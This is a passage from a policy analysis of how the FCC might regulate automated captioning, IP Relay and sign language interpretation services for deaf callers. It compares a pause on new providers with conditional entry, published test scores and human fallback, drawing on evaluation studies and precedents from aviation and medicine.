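A pause on new companies would not change the captions existing users get. It would only protect them from switching to a worse service, while also keeping them from switching to a new company that was better.

People who do not yet have a suitable service could lose more. In November 2025 the FCC proposed to end mandatory support for relay calls by text telephone and move the remaining users to IP Relay or captioned telephones. If it closed the old service while barring new ones, those users could choose only among companies already certified, even if none suited people who read braille, for example.

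The effect of a pause on certifications depends on what it covers. In June 2026 the FCC extended Global Caption's conditional certification so that people in prisons and jails would not lose their captions while the agency reviewed the company's applications. A pause on both new certifications and extensions would have cut them off. A pause on new certifications alone would still have stopped the company from expanding to the general public, as it has asked to do.

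Companies that are already certified would benefit from a pause. Hamilton Relay and CaptionCall, which sold human captioning, supported Sprint's request in 2018. Nagish opposed the 2024 petition, but it now has full certification until 2031, so a pause would protect it from new competitors.

TDI, NAD and HLAA argued that captioning companies already have too little reason to improve, because changing providers takes time and effort. A pause would give companies even less reason to improve, whereas the groups' other proposal, the right to switch to a CA during a call, would give them more. The groups also pointed out that records of when callers switched would show where each company's software failed. The FCC could use those records to set its limits, but only if it let automated services operate in the meantime.

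### Four questions for comparing relay with other fields

Aviation, medicine and finance offer precedents for holding automated services back, but they do not all support the same conclusion. Four questions help to sort them: whether a person is better at the task, whether there is time to take over, whether the user can see the failure, and whether the harm can be undone.

When an airliner lands itself in thick fog, pilots have no time to take over, so regulators require backup equipment that can finish the landing. An overdose from the Sedasys sedation machine could kill within minutes, but a trained person could act in time, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required one nearby. Patients could not tell when the IDx-DR eye-screening software had missed their disease, and eye doctors might have missed it too, so the FDA relied on a trial. A bank can usually reverse a wrong loan refusal,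 so a later review is useful.

The answers for relay calls differ by service:

| Question | Captioned telephone (IP CTS) | IP Relay | Automatic sign language interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person better at the task? | Not on the average call, but perhaps with unusual speech or noise | Uncertain, especially on difficult calls | Very probably, at present |
| Is there time to take over? | Usually, if a CA is free and the other party can wait | Usually, but the CA must replace the synthetic voice as well | Only if an interpreter is free |
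| Can the user see the failure? | Garbled text, yes; a fluent error, only with enough hearing | Garbled text, yes; a fluent error or a garbled voice, rarely | Often only from an odd reply |
| Can the harm be undone? | Usually, but not always on medical or emergency calls | The same | The same |

Captioned telephone calls most resemble IDx-DR. In both, the person is not clearly better than the software on average, and the worst errors look like correct answers. That precedent supports requiring proof before a company enters the market. But IDx knew roughly what its software had to achieve and could end its wait by running a successful trial. Under a general pause, an applicant has to wait for the FCC to write a standard, however good its captions are.

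The Sedasys precedent fits a 911 call, where harm can come quickly and an available CA could still help, but it fits a chat with a grandchild poorly. The requirement for a professional on site probably contributed to the machine's commercial failure, and a similar requirement could hurt small captioning companies.

In IP Relay, where users can rely only on the text, a human fallback is more valuable if CAs handle hard calls better than automated services do. The FCC could test this by comparing T-Mobile's CAs and the two automated services on the same calls.

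### Software that interprets sign language

Video relay service still depends on human interpreters, and there are not enough of them. Tran, Ladner and Bragg suggest in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* that software could help when no interpreter is available. In that situation, the alternative to imperfect software may be no interpretation.

The technology reached ordinary phones in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) introduced SL2T, a model that translates American Sign Language (ASL) into English text. The phone tracks points on the signer's hands, face and body and sends their positions, but not the video, to a server that translates them. Google trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. Deaf people can use SL2T to write messages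 or to answer someone in person. On December 1, Google extended it from the Pixel 11 to some other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones (Schenck, *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*, 2026).

A relay interpreter has a harder job. SL2T does not sign the other person's reply, so it covers only half of a conversation in which both parties use their own language. It also makes mistakes. In one of Google's examples, the English original described a feathered bird of prey that walked upright and had claws like a velociraptor. The translation said that the creature "eats grey" and left out the claws. A reader would notice that "eats grey" is wrong but could not tell that the claws were missing. The headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*, describes the appropriate use, and that limit would exclude many calls to doctors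 and banks.

Setting a threshold would be harder for signing than for captions. SL2T scored 70 on the FLEURS-ASL test, higher than any previously reported system. The score comes from BLEURT, software that estimates how closely a translation matches the meaning of a reference text. Like a word error rate, the score is an average, and it does not measure whether a caller would get the right appointment or dose.

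Some older scores are misleading in a more basic way. BLEU-4 rewards word sequences that match a reference translation, and a model can get many of these right by guessing what people usually say. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tested six translation models after hiding parts of the signer's body. With both hands hidden, three of the models kept 80 to 83 percent of their usual BLEU-4 score on a German Sign Language test. Hiding the face lowered scores more, leaving every model with 53 to 68 percent.

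These models worked on German and Chinese sign languages, and the German collection contained only 8,257 videos from nine interpreters. The results are therefore weak evidence about SL2T, which had far more training data. They do show that a high score on such a test does not prove that software understands signing. Ranum and colleagues propose turning the reference text into multiple-choice questions and checking whether someone who reads only the translation can answer them. For a call about a blood thinner, one question could be whether the patient may take ibuprofen. A translation that lost the "not" would lead the reader to the wrong answer even if every other word matched.

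Software that produces signs is even harder to judge. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) reports that its 13 deaf raters agreed less than raters in an earlier study of sign-to-text translation, and suggests that the lack of a clear definition of quality was a major difficulty. Studies with live users are also small. In *SignGPT* (2026), 12 deaf ASL users rated signed answers to 1,000 questions. All 12 were aged 20 to 30, which makes them a much less varied group than telephone users.

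A deaf caller would also have trouble noticing when software had voiced her signs incorrectly. *ReSCUE* (2026) tested translation with four signers and eight hearing partners. The signers judged its quality by whether their partners' responses were relevant and correct, which can reveal a wrong translation when it leads to a strange reply. But if the software turned "I can't take aspirin" into "I can take aspirin" and the doctor said "Good", both people might miss the error.

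The software could show the caller its English text before speaking it. The FCC has suggested captions as a check on human interpreters, and they might be even more useful with software. But deaf people vary in how easily they read English, and the FCC also asked whether captions could confuse users because ASL has a different grammar. Checking every sentence would also slow the call.

### What deaf organizations and interpreters want

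Organizations of deaf people and interpreters have asked for regulation before automatic interpreting becomes common. In 2024, *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, from the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, reported a survey of people who use ASL interpreters. Respondents put almost as much weight on the social side of interpreting, such as the norms of conversation, as on the quality of the technology. An accuracy score would not measure much of this social side.

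The heads of TDI and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf presented the group's work together in April 2024 (slides by Killian, Grieser and colleagues, 2024, in *ACCESS*). Interpreters have jobs to protect, but the call for rules also comes from TDI, which represents the people who would use the software. The group later became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (Co-SET), which describes itself as an effort to develop standards for equity and functional equivalence (Co-SET, 2024). Its aim of making automatic interpreting "safe and ethical" implies conditions on the technology that a company could eventually meet.

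The FCC already holds software back from video relay in practice, because its rules require the CA to be a qualified interpreter. A company that wanted payment for software alone would probably need a rule change or a new category of service. Keeping that requirement for now is easier to defend than a pause on captioning, because interpreters are very probably better at the task and nobody has a reliable test for software that translates in both directions. The requirement need not stop people from using tools like Google's when they choose to or when no interpreter is available.

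### Comparing five policies

The FCC could let automated companies enter freely, publish their test scores, admit them conditionally if they reach a threshold, require them all to offer a person, or pause new certifications. Each policy has a different effect on access, reliability and cost:

| Policy | Access | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Most choice, soonest | Depends on users noticing bad service and leaving | Lowest at first |
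| Published test scores | As much choice, and better informed | Improves if users or institutions act on the scores | Regular testing |
| Conditional entry with a threshold | A short delay, and weak services stay out | Sets a minimum, before and after entry | Testing and supervision |
| Compulsory human option | Helps people whom software serves badly, but may drive out small companies | Rescues obvious failures, but few fluent errors | Perhaps $46 million a year if a tenth of captioned minutes moved to CAs |
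| Pause | No new services | Leaves existing captions as they are | Little for the Fund directly, but less competition |

The choice between a pause and conditional entry depends on how well a test separates good services from bad ones. Suppose ten companies apply. Seven would serve callers at least as well as existing companies, and three would serve them worse. A fairly good test rejects two of the three bad companies and one of the seven good ones, so six good companies and one bad one enter. A pause would keep out the six good companies along with the bad one, so it is the better policy only if the bad company would do more harm than the six good ones combined would do good.

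If the test is useless and rejects half of each group at random, an average of 3.5 good companies and 1.5 bad ones enter. A pause is then better if the harm from a bad company is more than about 2.3 times the benefit from a good one. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning makes a pause easier to justify for sign language interpretation, where tests are poor, than for captions, which the National Test Lab has measured for years. If the FCC keeps testing, conditional certification also lets it remove a bad company that passed the first test.

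For captioned telephones, the best approach is therefore probably to admit services conditionally, require them to meet a threshold, and publish their scores. The FCC already has the conditional stage and the laboratory, but not the threshold. It could start with the committee's 2018 idea that automated services should match human captioners, require separate results for the worst-served groups, and apply the same limits to companies already in the market. The same review could cover privacy. The coalition worried that speech recognition companies would train their software on recordings of calls and let employees listen to them. The FCC could make each applicant prove that its supplier does neither.

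Some calls will still fail on services that meet the threshold, which is the reason to consider requiring a human option as well. The case for this is stronger in IP Relay, where the last human service could disappear and a small shared pool of CAs might be enough. In captioning, the FCC would have to weigh the cost against how often switching to a CA fixes a failing call, which it could measure at the companies that already let users switch.

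People in prison and others whose institution chooses the provider would gain little from open entry or from scores they cannot act on. A threshold would protect them without their having to act, and a human option would give them some help when the captions failed. The FCC could also require a prison to compare published scores before it signs a contract, and to let people held there report bad captions directly to the agency.
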